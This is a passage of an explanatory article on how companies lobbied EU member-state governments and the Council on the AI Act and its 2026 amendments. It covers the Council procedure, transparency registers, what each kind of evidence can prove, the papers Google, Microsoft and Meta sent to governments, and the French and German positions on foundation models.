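# Lobbying of EU member-state governments and the Council on the AI Act

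## How the Council negotiated the AI Act, and what evidence its lobbying leaves

The AI Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It bans a few uses, such as social scoring, and puts strict duties on "high-risk" systems. These include systems that employers, police or border authorities use and systems that serve as safety parts of regulated products. The Act puts few or no duties on most other AI. The final text also has rules for general-purpose AI models, the broadly trained models behind chatbots. The EU adopted the Act in 2024 and amended it in 2026 with a second law, the AI omnibus, which delayed some duties and narrowed others.

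The European Commission, the EU's executive, drafted both laws. Each text then needed the agreement of the European Parliament, which voters elect directly, and the Council of the EU, where ministers and officials of the 27 member states negotiate. Companies, trade associations and campaign groups lobbied all three institutions. Lobbying of the Council is the hardest to trace because it happens in 27 capitals as well as in Brussels, and most of the officials who negotiate in the Council have no EU-level duty to disclose whom they meet.

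### The route of the text

The Commission presented its proposal on 21 April 2021. In the Council, it went to the working party on telecommunications, a standing group of specialist officials. A member state's delegation there is usually an attaché from its permanent representation (its embassy to the EU). The attaché speaks on instructions from a ministry at home, so a lobbyist can approach either the negotiator in Brussels or the official in the capital who writes the instructions.

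Governments already had views on the AI Act when ministers debated the proposal on 14 October 2021. The views summarised by the Council of the EU (2021) included support for light governance and low costs for small firms, as well as for effective enforcement and human oversight. Lobbying may already have influenced these views. Three days before the debate, Facebook told a commissioner's staff that it was in touch with member states about the Act, according to minutes that Schyns (2023) obtained for *The Lobbying Ghost in the Machine*, a report for the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory.

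Member states take turns holding the Council presidency for six months. The presidency chairs the meetings and writes the compromise texts, so its officials are the obvious people to lobby. Slovenia produced the first compromise text in November 2021, which added general-purpose AI to the draft. France, which took over in January 2022, proposed requirements for such systems, and the working party discussed them on 17 May, as the Brussels news agency Agence Europe reported. Czechia finished the Council's text in the second half of the year. Microsoft wrote an open letter to the Czech presidency that autumn, and in September the US government sent the presidency a "non-paper", an unofficial document meant to influence a negotiation.

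When the working party has narrowed the disputes, the text goes to Coreper, the committee of the member states' ambassadors to the EU, and then to ministers. Few points are still open by then, and the useful contact for a lobbyist is an ambassador, an ambassador's deputy or a minister's office. Ministers adopted the Council's position, its "general approach", on 6 December 2022. It defined AI more narrowly than the Commission had (Pingen, 2023, *Council's Common Position on Artificial Intelligence Act*).

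The Council's voting rules affect which governments are most worth lobbying. A law of this type needs the support of at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. Four or more states can block it if together they hold more than 35% of the population. France, Germany and Italy easily exceed that share, so they would need only one more state to block a law.

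After the Parliament settled its position in June 2023, the Council, the Parliament and the Commission negotiated a final text in closed meetings called trilogues. Spain held the Council presidency from July and negotiated on behalf of the other governments, returning to them to ask for more flexibility. Agence Europe's *AI Act, Presidency of EU Council sounds out Member States* describes one such consultation, a working-party meeting on 5 July to prepare for a trilogue on the 18th. At this stage, a lobbyist can approach the presidency, which takes part in the negotiations, or the government of a country big enough to hold up the deal, where the head of government may make the final decision. Google and Microsoft sent papers to governments in these months, according to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte*, published in November 2023. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also travelled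 between Brussels and several capitals that year. Negotiators reached a deal in December 2023. The Council approved the Act on 21 May 2024, and it entered into force on 1 August, according to the Council of the EU's *Timeline*.

The Council took almost twenty months to reach a position on the original Act, but only about four on the omnibus. In a note of 23 September 2025, which Agence Europe obtained and reported in *EU27 remain divided over potential postponement of implementation of AI Act*, Denmark's presidency asked the other governments about a possible pause. The Commission made its proposal in November. Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council launches technical work on simplifying AI Act* reported that Cyprus, which took over the presidency in January 2026, began the technical work in the Antici Group, a circle of officials close to the ambassadors, instead of the telecom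 working party. The Council agreed its mandate on 13 March, negotiators reached a deal on 7 May, and the Council gave its final approval in late June (EUbusiness, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). Because the Council moved quickly and different officials handled the file, a group without standing contacts in the capitals had little time to make any.

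### What counts as lobbying the Council

Transparency International, the anti-corruption organisation, defines lobbying as direct or indirect communication with public officials, by or for an organised group, that aims to influence public decisions. Kergueno (2026) gives this definition in *Transparency Regulations and Ethical Lobbying in the EU*, a briefing for lobbyists. For the Council, it covers any approach by a company, association or campaign group to a national minister, official or negotiator that aims to change what their government does there. This includes meetings at a ministry in Berlin as well as in Brussels, and papers that a trade association sends on its members' behalf.

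The press also uses "lobbying" for pressure by one government on another, which is a different activity. Corporate Europe Observatory does the same when it writes of lobbying by "European industry and states". When France, Germany and Italy resisted binding rules for foundation models (the 2023 term for broadly trained models on which others build applications), they were negotiating as voting members of the Council. A news story that France "lobbied" against a rule is good evidence of the French position, but not of who, if anyone, persuaded France to take it.

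The EU's own rules make a similar distinction. The European Parliament, Council of the EU and European Commission's *Interinstitutional Agreement on a mandatory transparency register* (2021) excludes the activities of member states' authorities and of foreign governments acting through their own diplomats. The American non-paper of 2022 therefore needed no register entry, although it asked for things that large technology firms also wanted.

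### What the rules make public

Schyns wrote in 2023 that Council diplomats did not have to declare their lobby meetings, and that many member states had no register that made such meetings easy to track. As of 2026, EU rules still do not require diplomats to declare these meetings, but national practice has become more mixed.

The EU Transparency Register is a public database of lobbyists, with their interests, clients and budgets. The EU Transparency Register's *Guidelines* explain that registration is voluntary, although the title of the agreement on the register calls it "mandatory". The institutions press lobbyists to register by refusing certain contacts with those who have not. The Commission has the strictest rule, announced in the EU Transparency Register's *Commission adopts new transparency measures* (2024). Since January 2025, all its managers, down to heads of unit, may meet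 only registered lobbyists. In the Council, the equivalent rule binds only the General Secretariat, the institution's civil service, which does not vote or represent any government.

In the Council of the EU's *Political statement of the three institutions* (2021), the member states pledge that the ambassador and deputy ambassador at their permanent representation will meet only registered lobbyists while their country holds the presidency and in the six months before. The pledge therefore applies to two of the 27 countries at any given time. It does not cover the attachés who negotiate the text line by line, and it does not require anyone to publish a list of meetings. As of May 2026, the EU Transparency Register listed no other measure for permanent representations.

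The attachés were left out deliberately. In 2017 the governments took the view that meetings with their national experts in Brussels should remain a national matter, according to Agence Europe's *Member states ready to negotiate with European Parliament*. An anonymous EU official told Schyns that such contacts were part of the "hard core" of national sovereignty. When the agreement came up for review, delegations saw no need to revise it, according to the Council of the EU's *Interinstitutional Agreement on a mandatory Transparency Register* (2025).

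By Kergueno's count, six member states (Czechia, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland and Lithuania) have full national lobbying laws that can cover lobbying on EU matters. Another fourteen have incomplete laws, and the remaining seven have voluntary rules, no rules, or rules in preparation. He also counts fourteen permanent representations that apply registration or disclosure rules of their own. Civil Society Europe's *analysis of the transparency of the Member States Permanent Representations* (2025) found that over half published a list of their ambassadors' meetings, but only 10 of the 27 had updated it in the previous six months. Ireland and Lithuania published no list at all, even though both have full lobbying laws. The Permanent Representation of the Netherlands to the EU discloses well beyond its ambassadors' meetings. Its *Transparency lists 2026* (2026) give the names, dates and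 topics of stakeholder meetings, and the department that took part.

Germany matters most here because of its votes and because its permanent representation told Corporate Europe Observatory in 2019 that it had no records of meetings with lobbyists, as EUobserver reported in *EU embassies 'shockingly' opaque about lobbyists*. Its national register now contains information that meeting lists lack. The law in force since 1 March 2024 covers contacts with the federal government down to heads of unit (Bundestag, *Konsolidierte Fassung des seit dem 1. März 2024 geltenden Lobbyregistergesetzes (LobbyRG)*, 2024). Lobbyists must name the German or EU bills they want to influence. They must also upload their main position papers, with the date and a general description of the recipient, unless the papers were already published in a formal consultation. These entries stay public for eight years after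 the lobbyist removes them from the current version.

The German law does not require a list of individual meetings or count contacts with case officers below head of unit, and a firm need not register for merely answering a ministry's direct request for information. These duties began almost three months after the December 2023 deal, so the register is quite useful for studying lobbying on the omnibus but of very little use for the Act itself.

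### What each kind of evidence can prove

The strongest evidence comes from documents that public bodies have released, usually after access-to-documents requests. A company's paper in a ministry's files proves what the company asked for, how it worded the request, and that the ministry received it. Minutes prove what governments said. Those of 17 May 2022, which Schyns obtained, show that some delegations welcomed the French text on general-purpose AI and others wanted such systems left out of the law altogether. The record for the omnibus is more detailed. The Council of the EU's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026) sets out the written comments of 21 named delegations, clause by clause. A reader can compare a company's paper with a delegation's comments to see whether the wording matches and which came first. Even a close match does not prove that the official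 copied the company, since both may have taken the wording from someone else.

Register entries are weaker evidence than released documents. They prove that an organisation declared an interest in a bill, or that an ambassador met it on a certain day, but they rarely show what anyone said. A German entry with a paper attached comes close to a released document, but it identifies the recipient only by a general label. Open letters show that the signatories took a public position and wanted attention, not that they had access to policymakers.

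Leaks are harder to assess as evidence. A genuine leaked document is as good as a released one for anyone who has it, but readers of a news story see only what the reporter selected. Agence Europe consulted 226 pages of delegations' comments, dated 11 February 2026, for *EU27 propose new amendments to omnibus on AI* and concluded that governments were moving away from the Commission's version. That is probably right, but subscribers have to trust the agency's summary.

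Anonymous interviews are the weakest evidence, although they are often the only source on motives. Corporate Europe Observatory relied on an unnamed person with knowledge of the trilogues when it reported that Germany increasingly supported the French position. Later events could confirm that claim, but there is no way to test the opinion of another unnamed source, a technology expert, that Microsoft is "the best lobbying entity in Brussels".

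Much of the public record on company lobbying of the Council in 2022 and 2023 comes from one organisation, Corporate Europe Observatory, which describes itself as a research and campaign group that works to expose and challenge corporate influence on EU policy. For the February 2023 report, Schyns used documents from the Commission, Council documents that she requested through Sweden's permanent representation, public data on Parliament meetings, and interviews with about a dozen Brussels insiders and experts. (Her note on methods says "Council of Europe", a separate human rights organisation, but the documents are clearly from the Council of the EU.) The French and Czech permanent representations, which had chaired the negotiations in 2022, did not respond to her request for comment. The November report again drew on the Swedish government's files, which the group published in full, so anyone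 can check its reading of them.

The documents are good evidence regardless of who requested them, but the Swedish files show only what reached Sweden. The group describes the company papers as shared with member states, which is plausible, since a firm has little reason to write a position paper for Stockholm alone. The files don't show what the same firm told officials in Paris or Berlin, in writing or by telephone. Some of the conclusions also go further than the documents support. Schyns concedes that secrecy makes it hard to establish how the lobbying played out in the Council, but writes in the same sentence that it "certainly appears to have had the desired effect". That inference from the outcome may be correct, but governments that wanted lighter rules for their own reasons would have produced the same text.

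Her report also states that business lobbies outnumbered trade unions and NGOs thirteen to one in the Council. It does not give the period, the number of meetings or the governments this ratio covers, and does not tie it to AI. According to EUobserver, as of 2019 fewer than a handful of member states had given the group any insight into their lobby meetings, which seems too little to compute a reliable figure for all 27.

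Corporate Europe Observatory's better-known figures are based on actual counts of meetings, but they cover the Commission and the Parliament rather than the Council. The group found that senior Commission officials held 97 meetings on AI in 2023, of which 84 were with companies and trade associations, twelve with civil society and one with academics. For the Parliament, Schyns counted 1,012 meetings on AI that members had recorded by mid-January 2023, 56% of them with companies and trade associations. In 2023 that share rose to 67% (185 of 277). The Parliament's data are also incomplete, because most members reported meetings voluntarily and their assistants, who do much of the drafting, did not have to report any.

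*Byte by byte* argues that large technology firms weakened the Act with the support of big member states, but its statistics on access come from the Commission and the Parliament. This mismatch makes it easy to apply the statistics to the Council by mistake, which is a common error. Neither the 84 of 97 nor the 56% includes any meetings with a national ministry, an attaché or an ambassador. Nobody has published a count of the meetings that national governments held on the AI Act, so the imbalance in the Council may have been smaller or much larger.

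## What companies asked governments for in papers and open letters

Companies' written requests to governments are easier to trace than their meetings because many of the requests are public. The first large batch dates from 2022 and concerns general-purpose AI, which the Commission had left out of its proposal. According to Council minutes that Schyns obtained, the Commission saw no need to define such systems because the law regulated only high-risk uses.

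### The dispute over general-purpose AI in 2022

The French presidency's text of May 2022 brought general-purpose AI under the law, with lighter duties than for high-risk systems. Developers would have checked their own compliance. The text's broad definition of general-purpose AI covered systems for tasks such as image and speech recognition, including open-source software, according to Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, French EU Council Presidency defines requirements for general purpose systems*. Delegations were divided over the text. Google complained to the Commission that the text "completely shifts the burden" to the providers of general-purpose AI.

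In its open letter to the Czech Council presidency that autumn, Microsoft wrote that the Act needed no section on general-purpose AI, and that a developer who does not know what a tool is for cannot meet any of the high-risk requirements.

BSA | The Software Alliance, a trade association that Microsoft founded in 1988, organised a joint letter in September. Nine other industry groups joined it, Bordelon (2022) reported in *Tech Lobby Urges EU to Avoid Regs on "General AI"*. The groups urged the EU institutions as a whole, not the Council specifically, to reject the proposals on general-purpose AI. They mainly argued that most uses of these systems carry little risk and that the Czech text would harm open-source development in Europe.

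The European Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology firms, advised its members not to sign. Its secretary general, Sebastiano Toffaletti, told Schyns that large technology companies had approached some of them. He saw no benefit for his members, since a law that left out general-purpose AI would put the heavy compliance duties on the small firms that build products with it. Allied for Startups did sign. Its sponsors include Google, Apple, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta, although it says they have no vote and that it forms its positions with its member associations. It pointed out that the duties would apply to many European start-ups. Both groups may have been representing their members honestly, because start-ups that train their own models and start-ups that buy access to someone else's have opposite interests on this issue.

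The U.S. government objected next, in its *U.S. Non-Paper regarding the September 2022 Revisions* (2022). Schyns dates the non-paper to September, but it responds to that month's Czech changes and may well be from October. The digital policy think tank Open Future published a note on it, *US government AI Act non-paper argues against obligations on GPAI providers* (2022), on 24 October. The Americans argued that suppliers often cannot see how customers use a general-purpose system, which would make the Act's risk-management duties burdensome and sometimes impossible to meet. They also thought the definition of AI was too wide. According to CEPA's *US and Europe look set to clash over artificial intelligence*, they even resisted making suppliers cooperate with the firms that use their systems.

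### What the general approach gave them

The Council's ambassadors sent the text to ministers on 25 November 2022 (Council of the EU, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2022). It still covered general-purpose AI, in a new Article 4b. According to Bitkom (2023), Germany's digital industry association, a provider whose general-purpose system might become part of a high-risk system would have to meet the requirements for high-risk AI, but only as far as a later Commission act specified. The Commission would first have to hold a consultation and carry out an impact assessment. A provider could avoid the requirements entirely by ruling out all high-risk uses in its instructions.

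Microsoft and the BSA group therefore failed in their main demand, to keep general-purpose AI out of the law. They did get a delay, which Schyns estimated at a year and a half or more, and an exemption for any provider that included a disclaimer in its instructions. The law firm Taylor Wessing's *AI Act at risk* (2023) presents the Czech text as going further than the French one, because it would apply the full high-risk duties to general-purpose systems with high-risk uses, whereas Schyns calls it kicking the can down the road. Both descriptions are fair, since the duties became heavier on paper but no company would have to meet any of them until the Commission acted.

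Open Future's *New Czech presidency compromise proposal* (2022) shows that on 23 September, four days before Bordelon reported the BSA letter, the Czech text already left the duties to a later Commission act. Neither that letter nor the American paper can have caused the delay. Earlier lobbying might have done so. Google, for example, had argued since the spring that general-purpose models should not have to follow the high-risk rules.

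Business did better on the definition of AI, which the Council narrowed, as the Americans had wanted. In a statement of 30 November, BusinessEurope (2022), the main European employers' federation, praised the definition and the way the Council classified high-risk systems, but said it was still "gravely troubled" by the overall direction, partly because of general-purpose AI. The ambassadors had already finished their work, so the statement was unlikely to change the text. An *Open letter on the proposed regulation of artificial intelligence* (2022), which a Czech industry federation posted earlier in November, was better timed. It called for the law to separate "developers", who supply general-purpose systems and pre-trained models, from "deployers", who put them to use. Companies returned to this distinction repeatedly in 2023.

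### The papers sent to member states in 2023

By the summer of 2023, ChatGPT had made foundation models famous, and the Parliament had voted for duties on all of them, whatever their use. During the trilogues, Google, Microsoft and Meta sent governments detailed responses, which Corporate Europe Observatory obtained from Sweden.

The companies wanted slightly different things. In early September Google asked for rules that would apply only to the most capable foundation models, and only when deployed for high-risk uses. Microsoft thought the Council's approach would treat too many harmless systems as high-risk, and preferred the Parliament's, which it called "more targeted". It then asked for the Parliament's version to be softened by exempting models not on the market and deleting the references to independent experts.

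They were closer on the details:

- **Copyright.** The Parliament wanted developers to publish a summary of the copyrighted material in their training data. Microsoft called this disproportionate and Google called it unnecessary, while Meta thought that the AI Act was the wrong place to regulate copyright.
- **Transparency.** Microsoft wanted the duty to tell people about AI to cover only images, audio and video, and Google wanted it to cover only deepfakes. Corporate Europe Observatory points out that either change would have exempted many chatbots, which produce text.
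- **Environment.** Microsoft wanted to report on energy efficiency instead of environmental impact. Google and Meta also objected to the reporting duty.

Meta sent member states the most elaborate document, a 134-page table in the format that negotiators use in trilogues. A trilogue table has four columns, for the Commission's text, the Parliament's, the Council's and the draft agreement. Meta's version had "Meta's suggestion" in the fourth column and gave reasons for rewording dozens of provisions. An official who agreed with a suggestion could have copied it directly into a government's comments.

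The European AI Forum's *Regulation of Foundation Models / General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act* (2023) describes three tiers of duties that the Spanish presidency proposed in October. All foundation models would have transparency duties. "Very capable" models, identified by the computing power used to train them, would have more. A third tier would cover general-purpose systems with very many users.

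In *Considerations regarding a tiered approach for foundation models and general purpose AI* (2023), Google argued that computing power is a poor measure of risk, since two models can use the same amount while only one of the developers cleans its data and tests for safety. It added that better algorithms let smaller models catch up with larger ones. Google also considered user numbers a poor measure, because a system with few users can do great harm if those users make decisions in critical sectors. It preferred to measure performance, which it compared to crash-testing a car rather than inspecting the factory.

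In its October paper, Google rejected outright the tier based on user numbers. For the most advanced foundation models, it proposed a code of practice written by the Commission with industry and outside experts, and it was willing to discuss an extra tier based on performance. But it wanted voluntary codes to settle which models that tier would cover and what their developers would have to do, which would have left little for the law to enforce. The paper's position is still softer than the one Corporate Europe Observatory attributes to Google, which is that negotiators should reject the tier for advanced foundation models.

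The crash-test comparison is also inconsistent with the rest of the paper. Carmakers must pass crash tests before they can sell a new model in the EU, and they do not certify the results alone. Google opposed compulsory external testing both before and after release. It had practical reasons, including that there were too few qualified testers, that there were no agreed standards and that one tester might learn the secrets of several competitors. These serious difficulties are reasons to build up a testing system, but they don't show that developers should do all the testing themselves.

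### Should developers or deployers carry the duties?

Most of these papers rest on the argument that the risk of an AI system depends on its use, so the law should put the duties on whoever chooses the use. Bitkom gave the clearest example, in which a company builds both a skin-cancer detector and a tool for screening job applicants on the same foundation model. The detector needs to take skin colour into account but the hiring tool must not, so the model's developer, who may know of neither product, cannot say whether sensitivity to skin colour is a fault. CCIA Europe's *Asymmetric Regulation of Foundation Models in the EU AI Act* (2023), a letter from a trade association of computer and internet firms, adds that a small company can cause huge damage, so the size of a model or its maker is a bad guide to who needs regulating.

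Opponents replied that some risks are in the model before anyone deploys it. According to the Mozilla Foundation's *The AI Act foundation models from gridlock to go ahead*, a small firm that builds on a flawed model may be unable to fix the flaw, yet would be legally required to. Stanford CRFM (2023), a university research centre on foundation models, called it "myopic" to place all burdens on application developers, because model providers often have the bargaining power to dictate contracts. In *Protect the EU AI Act* (2023), the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from advanced AI, disputed the related claim that the law regulates other products only as finished, user-facing systems. It noted that companies such as OpenAI already charge for access.

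The other disagreement was about cost. Stanford CRFM proposed a public transparency report for every foundation model and estimated what each of its sixteen items would cost a developer beyond normal practice. It rated thirteen as minimal and three as "some cost": the sources of the training data, a summary of that data, and the model's risks with the steps taken to reduce them. The centre left out the cost of lawyers and conceded that its estimates might be wrong. It also challenged developers to name the items they found especially onerous.

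Bitkom's example shows that a developer cannot complete a risk assessment for every possible product. It is not an argument against duties that are the same for every product, such as describing the training data or testing for known weaknesses. Bitkom also wanted providers to give deployers technical documentation and instructions. The dispute was therefore over the narrower question of how much developers must hand over, and whether a regulator would decide this or it would be left to private contracts.

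Bitkom supported the Council's rule that a provider could avoid liability by excluding high-risk uses. It also wanted to let a deployer take on the provider's duties by contract, though the provider would still have to supply the information needed to comply. That might work between two large companies, but a start-up that depends on one of a few model suppliers would probably have to sign whatever the supplier offered, as the European Digital SME Alliance feared in 2022.

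### Did Microsoft know the talks from inside?

One of the Swedish documents is an "updated position" dated 13 October 2023, in which Microsoft told member states that the rules should focus only on the most capable category of foundation models. Corporate Europe Observatory writes that the press first reported the tiered approach on 17 October, and concludes that Microsoft had inside knowledge of the trilogues.

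The press had reported the idea two weeks earlier. Open Future's *Commission proposes a “two tier compromise solution” for foundation models* (2023), dated 3 October, cites a report by the news outlet Contexte that the Commission had suggested two tiers orally in that week's trilogue, with size as a possible criterion, and planned to present the option to member states on 6 October. One of the Parliament's negotiators also said publicly that the parties were starting to agree on foundation models, according to Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook*. Microsoft could have taken the idea from the news, or from Google, which had asked in early September for a focus on the most capable models.

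Microsoft may still have had inside information, but that would not have been unusual, because papers from these closed talks seem to have reached lobbyists of all sizes. Bitkom's paper, whose file carries the same date, welcomes a non-paper by France, Czechia, Denmark, Estonia and Ireland and a statement by the German government, both of which aimed to take foundation models out of the Act. The European AI Forum, a much smaller lobby than Microsoft, responded point by point to the Spanish presidency's report on the day of the trilogue for which Spain had prepared it.

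### The executives' letter of June 2023

The best-known appeal of 2023 came from European industry. On 30 June, more than 150 people, most of them senior executives, published an *Open letter to the representatives of the European Commission, the European Council*. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, its initiators were René Obermann, the chairman of Airbus; Jeannette zu Fürstenberg of the investment fund La Famiglia; and Cédric O, a former French digital minister who was advising the start-up Mistral AI.

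Many signatories ran large companies that mainly use AI, such as Siemens, Renault, Carrefour and Deutsche Telekom. Others had models to sell, including all three founders of Mistral AI. Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, also signed, so the appeal was not purely European. Signatories did not necessarily oppose binding duties. The law professor Philipp Hacker signed, although he had proposed his own layered rules for foundation models and Stanford CRFM counts him among the academics in favour of requirements.

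The letter's addressees are a little unclear. It names the European Council alongside the Commission and the Parliament, but the European Council consists of heads of state and government and does not negotiate laws, so the signatories probably meant the Council of the EU. *Business Leaders Sound the Alarm* (Krempl and Hahn) reads it that way, while *Over 150 top execs fear Europe will create a ‘critical productivity gap’* (Shin, 2023) mentions only the Parliament. The letter certainly targeted the Parliament's text.

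The signatories objected that this text regulated foundation models heavily regardless of how they were used. They expected high compliance costs and liability risks to drive companies and investors abroad and open a productivity gap with the United States. They still wanted developers to build models with care, label AI-generated content and test new models for safety before release, and wrote that these requirements "must be enforced". They proposed that the law state only broad principles. A new EU body of experts would turn these into rules and adapt them as the technology changed, consulting business in the process.

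This would have moved the hard decisions out of the legislature, much as the Council had done by leaving decisions to a later Commission act. The signatories did not say who would sit on the body or what powers it would have, so it is unclear whether the rules would have been lighter.

Dragoș Tudorache, one of the Parliament's lead negotiators, responded that an aggressive lobby of a few was hijacking serious companies, and that the Parliament's text required transparency and "nothing else". He understated the requirements, since by Bitkom's account the text also required developers to reduce risks, control the quality of their data, limit energy use and run a quality management system. The executives were complaining about a real burden, though their forecast of an exodus was speculative. Georg Ringe, a law professor whom Shin interviewed, expected the cost to fall mostly on start-ups, because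 companies like Google have "an armada of lawyers".

### Start-ups and trade associations in autumn 2023

On 29 September 2023, fifteen trade associations addressed the Council and the Parliament by name in a *Joint industry call for a risk-based AI Act that truly fosters innovation*. The signatories included American-led groups such as BSA and AmCham EU, and nine national associations from France, Germany, Italy, Lithuania, Poland and Slovakia, which were better placed to follow up with ministries at home. The signatories asked that the rules cover general-purpose systems and foundation models only in high-risk applications. Under their proposal, developers could forbid high-risk uses or limit their liability for what others did.

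CCIA Europe sent its letter on 19 October to three members of the Parliament and to a "Mr Romero" and a "Mr Valle", probably officials of the Spanish presidency. It opposed stricter duties for the largest models, calling them "a penalty for success". It also warned that lawmakers had spent 18 months deciding which companies would face the strictest duties in the EU's Digital Services Act, but had only weeks to make a similar decision for AI.

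The German start-ups Aleph Alpha, Lengoo and Nyonic joined the European AI Forum's statement of 24 October, which was addressed to all three institutions. Like Google, the signatories rejected computing power as a threshold, but they accepted tiers and wanted to base them on openness. A developer that published its model, its risk documentation and a guide to responsible use would have few further duties. A developer that kept its model closed would face regular testing by vetted outsiders before release and independent audits afterwards. The proposed heavier burden on companies with closed leading models shows that the European start-ups were not simply repeating the American companies' requests.

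Other papers from these months were public statements addressed to no particular government. DIGITALEUROPE (2023), a large trade association whose members include foundation model developers, published its paper on 18 October, and Stanford CRFM lists it among the opponents of a two-tier system. DOT Europe's *AI Act*, a joint statement with other associations in late November, criticises the "highly capable" and "high impact" categories. On 30 November, the German AI Association (2023), whose chairman and chief executive had both signed the June letter, welcomed the search for a compromise between the Parliament and the governments of Germany, France and Italy.

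### From changing the rules to pausing them

After the Act became law, businesses also asked for more time. When the Commission proposed delays in the AI omnibus, DIGITALEUROPE called the omnibus "a necessary pause to enable real simplification" in the title of its February 2026 paper, presenting the delay as a first step towards changing the rules. Governments could support a pause more easily than the earlier requests because it did not reopen the 2023 arguments over who should be responsible for what.

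## Whether company lobbying changed governments' positions

Anyone who claims that a company changed the AI Act by lobbying a national government has to show five things:

1. The company had access to the people who set the government's position.
2. It asked them for a specific change.
3. The government then took that position.
4. The government would not have done so without the lobbying.
5. The government's position changed the law.

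The hardest thing to establish is what a government would have done without the lobbying. The effect on the law is also uncertain, because the Parliament and most other governments had to agree. The public evidence is detailed enough to test whether lobbying changed a government's position in two cases: foundation models in 2023 and machinery in 2026.

### Mistral AI, Aleph Alpha and their governments

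The start-up Aleph Alpha had 12 meetings with German ministers and state secretaries between June and November 2023, including Chancellor Olaf Scholz and the ministers for economic and digital affairs, according to Corporate Europe Observatory (2024). Its founder, Jonas Andrulis, also met the whole cabinet at a government retreat that August. The count does not show how many of the meetings dealt with the AI Act. Papers that the German watchdog LobbyControl obtained show that Aleph Alpha asked for the law to regulate applications of AI but not the models themselves. The German government later argued for the same thing.

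The evidence on Mistral AI concerns personal contacts more than documents. The company, founded in April 2023, had 22 employees when President Emmanuel Macron invited it to dinner at the Elysée Palace with Dust, another French start-up. Dust's founder, Stanislas Polu, wrote afterwards that he had said something one week and seen "the highest instance of the state" make an announcement based on it the next. Corporate Europe Observatory treats this as a sign of influence on the French position, but the quoted message does not mention the AI Act, and Polu was not speaking for Mistral.

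Cédric O is the more important link. As France's digital minister in 2022, he said "we need more regulation", even if that meant different rules in Europe and the United States. A year later he was working for Mistral and helping to organise the executives' open letter against the Parliament's text. He and Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, also sat with Meta, Google and large French companies on a committee that advised the French prime minister on generative AI.

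France's transparency authority had forbidden O to lobby his former government colleagues or own shares in technology companies after he left office. Corporate Europe Observatory repeats a report that his Mistral shares earned him 23 million euros, and writes that French senators criticised his conflict of interest. It cites no ruling that he broke the restrictions and gives no reply from him. Advice that a government asks for is not lobbying in the usual sense, but the committee seat proves access. No document is as good evidence of Mistral's specific request as Aleph Alpha's papers are of that company's request.

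### Would France and Germany have resisted anyway?

On 10 November 2023, France and Germany asked for the planned rules for foundation models to be withdrawn, and the Parliament's negotiators reportedly ended the trilogue meeting early. The two governments argued that the rules would hurt home-grown companies such as Mistral, according to IAPP's *After unexpected roadblock, AI Act negotiations move forward under pressure*. With Italy, they then published a joint position in favour of "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". Bareis (2023), in *BigTech's Efforts to Derail the AI Act*, attributes this to pressure from Aleph Alpha and Mistral but does not document the pressure. He objects that nobody outside the companies would check whether they followed the codes, and that they would face no sanctions for breaking them.

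France seems to have changed its position. In May 2022 its Council presidency proposed duties for general-purpose AI, and eighteen months later France was resisting them. Mistral's founding and O's change of view both came between those dates, but so did the release of ChatGPT, which made governments think harder about the industry. Also, a presidency drafts texts that other governments can accept, so the 2022 proposal may never have been what France wanted.

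The rival explanation is that these governments wanted a domestic AI industry and would have protected it without any lobbying. An internal memo at Germany's economy ministry in April 2023, before Aleph Alpha's run of meetings, recommended making the ministry "visible" in AI because the subject was getting so much media coverage. This is fairly weak evidence, since a minister can want publicity for AI and still favour strict rules. The behaviour of other governments is better evidence. Some delegations had opposed rules for general-purpose AI almost a year before Mistral existed. Czechia, Denmark, Estonia and Ireland, none of them known for building foundation models, joined France in the 2023 non-paper against covering such models.

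The two explanations are compatible. A government that wants a national champion will ask the company what it needs and use the answer as its own argument. In that case, lobbying did not create the governments' aim, but it may have made their position more extreme. France and Germany might have settled for light duties if Mistral and Aleph Alpha had said they could accept them. No released document shows whether the two governments would have done so.

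### What the joint position achieved

The three governments did not get self-regulation. The December 2023 deal set binding rules for all general-purpose models and stricter ones for models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Google and Aleph Alpha had opposed such a threshold.

Corporate Europe Observatory still counts the result as a victory for the companies, and they did gain a lot compared with the Parliament's text. Negotiators dropped most of the duties the Parliament had proposed, such as checks on fundamental rights, and left mainly transparency rules for models below the threshold. According to the group, only OpenAI's GPT-4 was above the threshold at the time.

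Spain's presidency had already proposed tiered duties in October, before France, Germany and Italy took their joint position. Their resistance therefore cannot be why the law has two levels. It may have made the duties at each level lighter, or helped to remove the separate tier that Spain had wanted for very widely used systems.

The companies were content with the final Act. Mensch told *Le Monde* that it was "perfectly manageable for us". Andrulis called it fine and said that "a lot of work" had led to significant improvements at the end. He did not say whose work it was, and neither he nor Mensch came closer than this to claiming credit.

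France continued to press for lighter rules. In February 2026 it asked to raise the computing threshold tenfold, to 10^26 operations, arguing that the existing one caught models with no proven systemic risk (Council of the EU, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, delegations' written comments, WK 3257/2026). This looks like a settled French preference, although Mistral may also have kept lobbying.

### The question about Microsoft

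In February 2024 Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft, which invested 15 million euros in it. The journalist Luca Bertuzzi asked whether the companies had already been planning the partnership during the negotiations on the Act. He reported that many people involved in the Act had noticed the large American firms lobbying less towards the end, while Mistral did the "dirty work" for them. Green members of the Parliament asked two commissioners to examine whether Mistral had been a front for Microsoft, and the Commission said it would look at the partnership under competition law.

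Corporate Europe Observatory reports these questions in an article published just before the Parliament's final vote in March 2024. It cites no evidence that Microsoft and Mistral were negotiating before the December deal. Their requests also differed. Microsoft accepted rules for the most capable models, while France and Germany argued for no binding duties on any model. A front for Microsoft would presumably have asked for what Microsoft wanted. Microsoft stood to gain from either outcome, so a quiet period in its lobbying would have made sense even without an arrangement with Mistral.

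### Machinery in 2026: what Germany wanted

The dispute over machinery concerned two lists of product laws in an annex to the AI Act, Section A and Section B. Section A has twelve laws, including those on machinery, toys and medical devices. If a product under one of them contains high-risk AI, the manufacturer has to meet the Act's requirements directly. For products under Section B, such as aircraft, the EU is supposed to write matching requirements into each sector's own law, and most of the Act does not apply directly.

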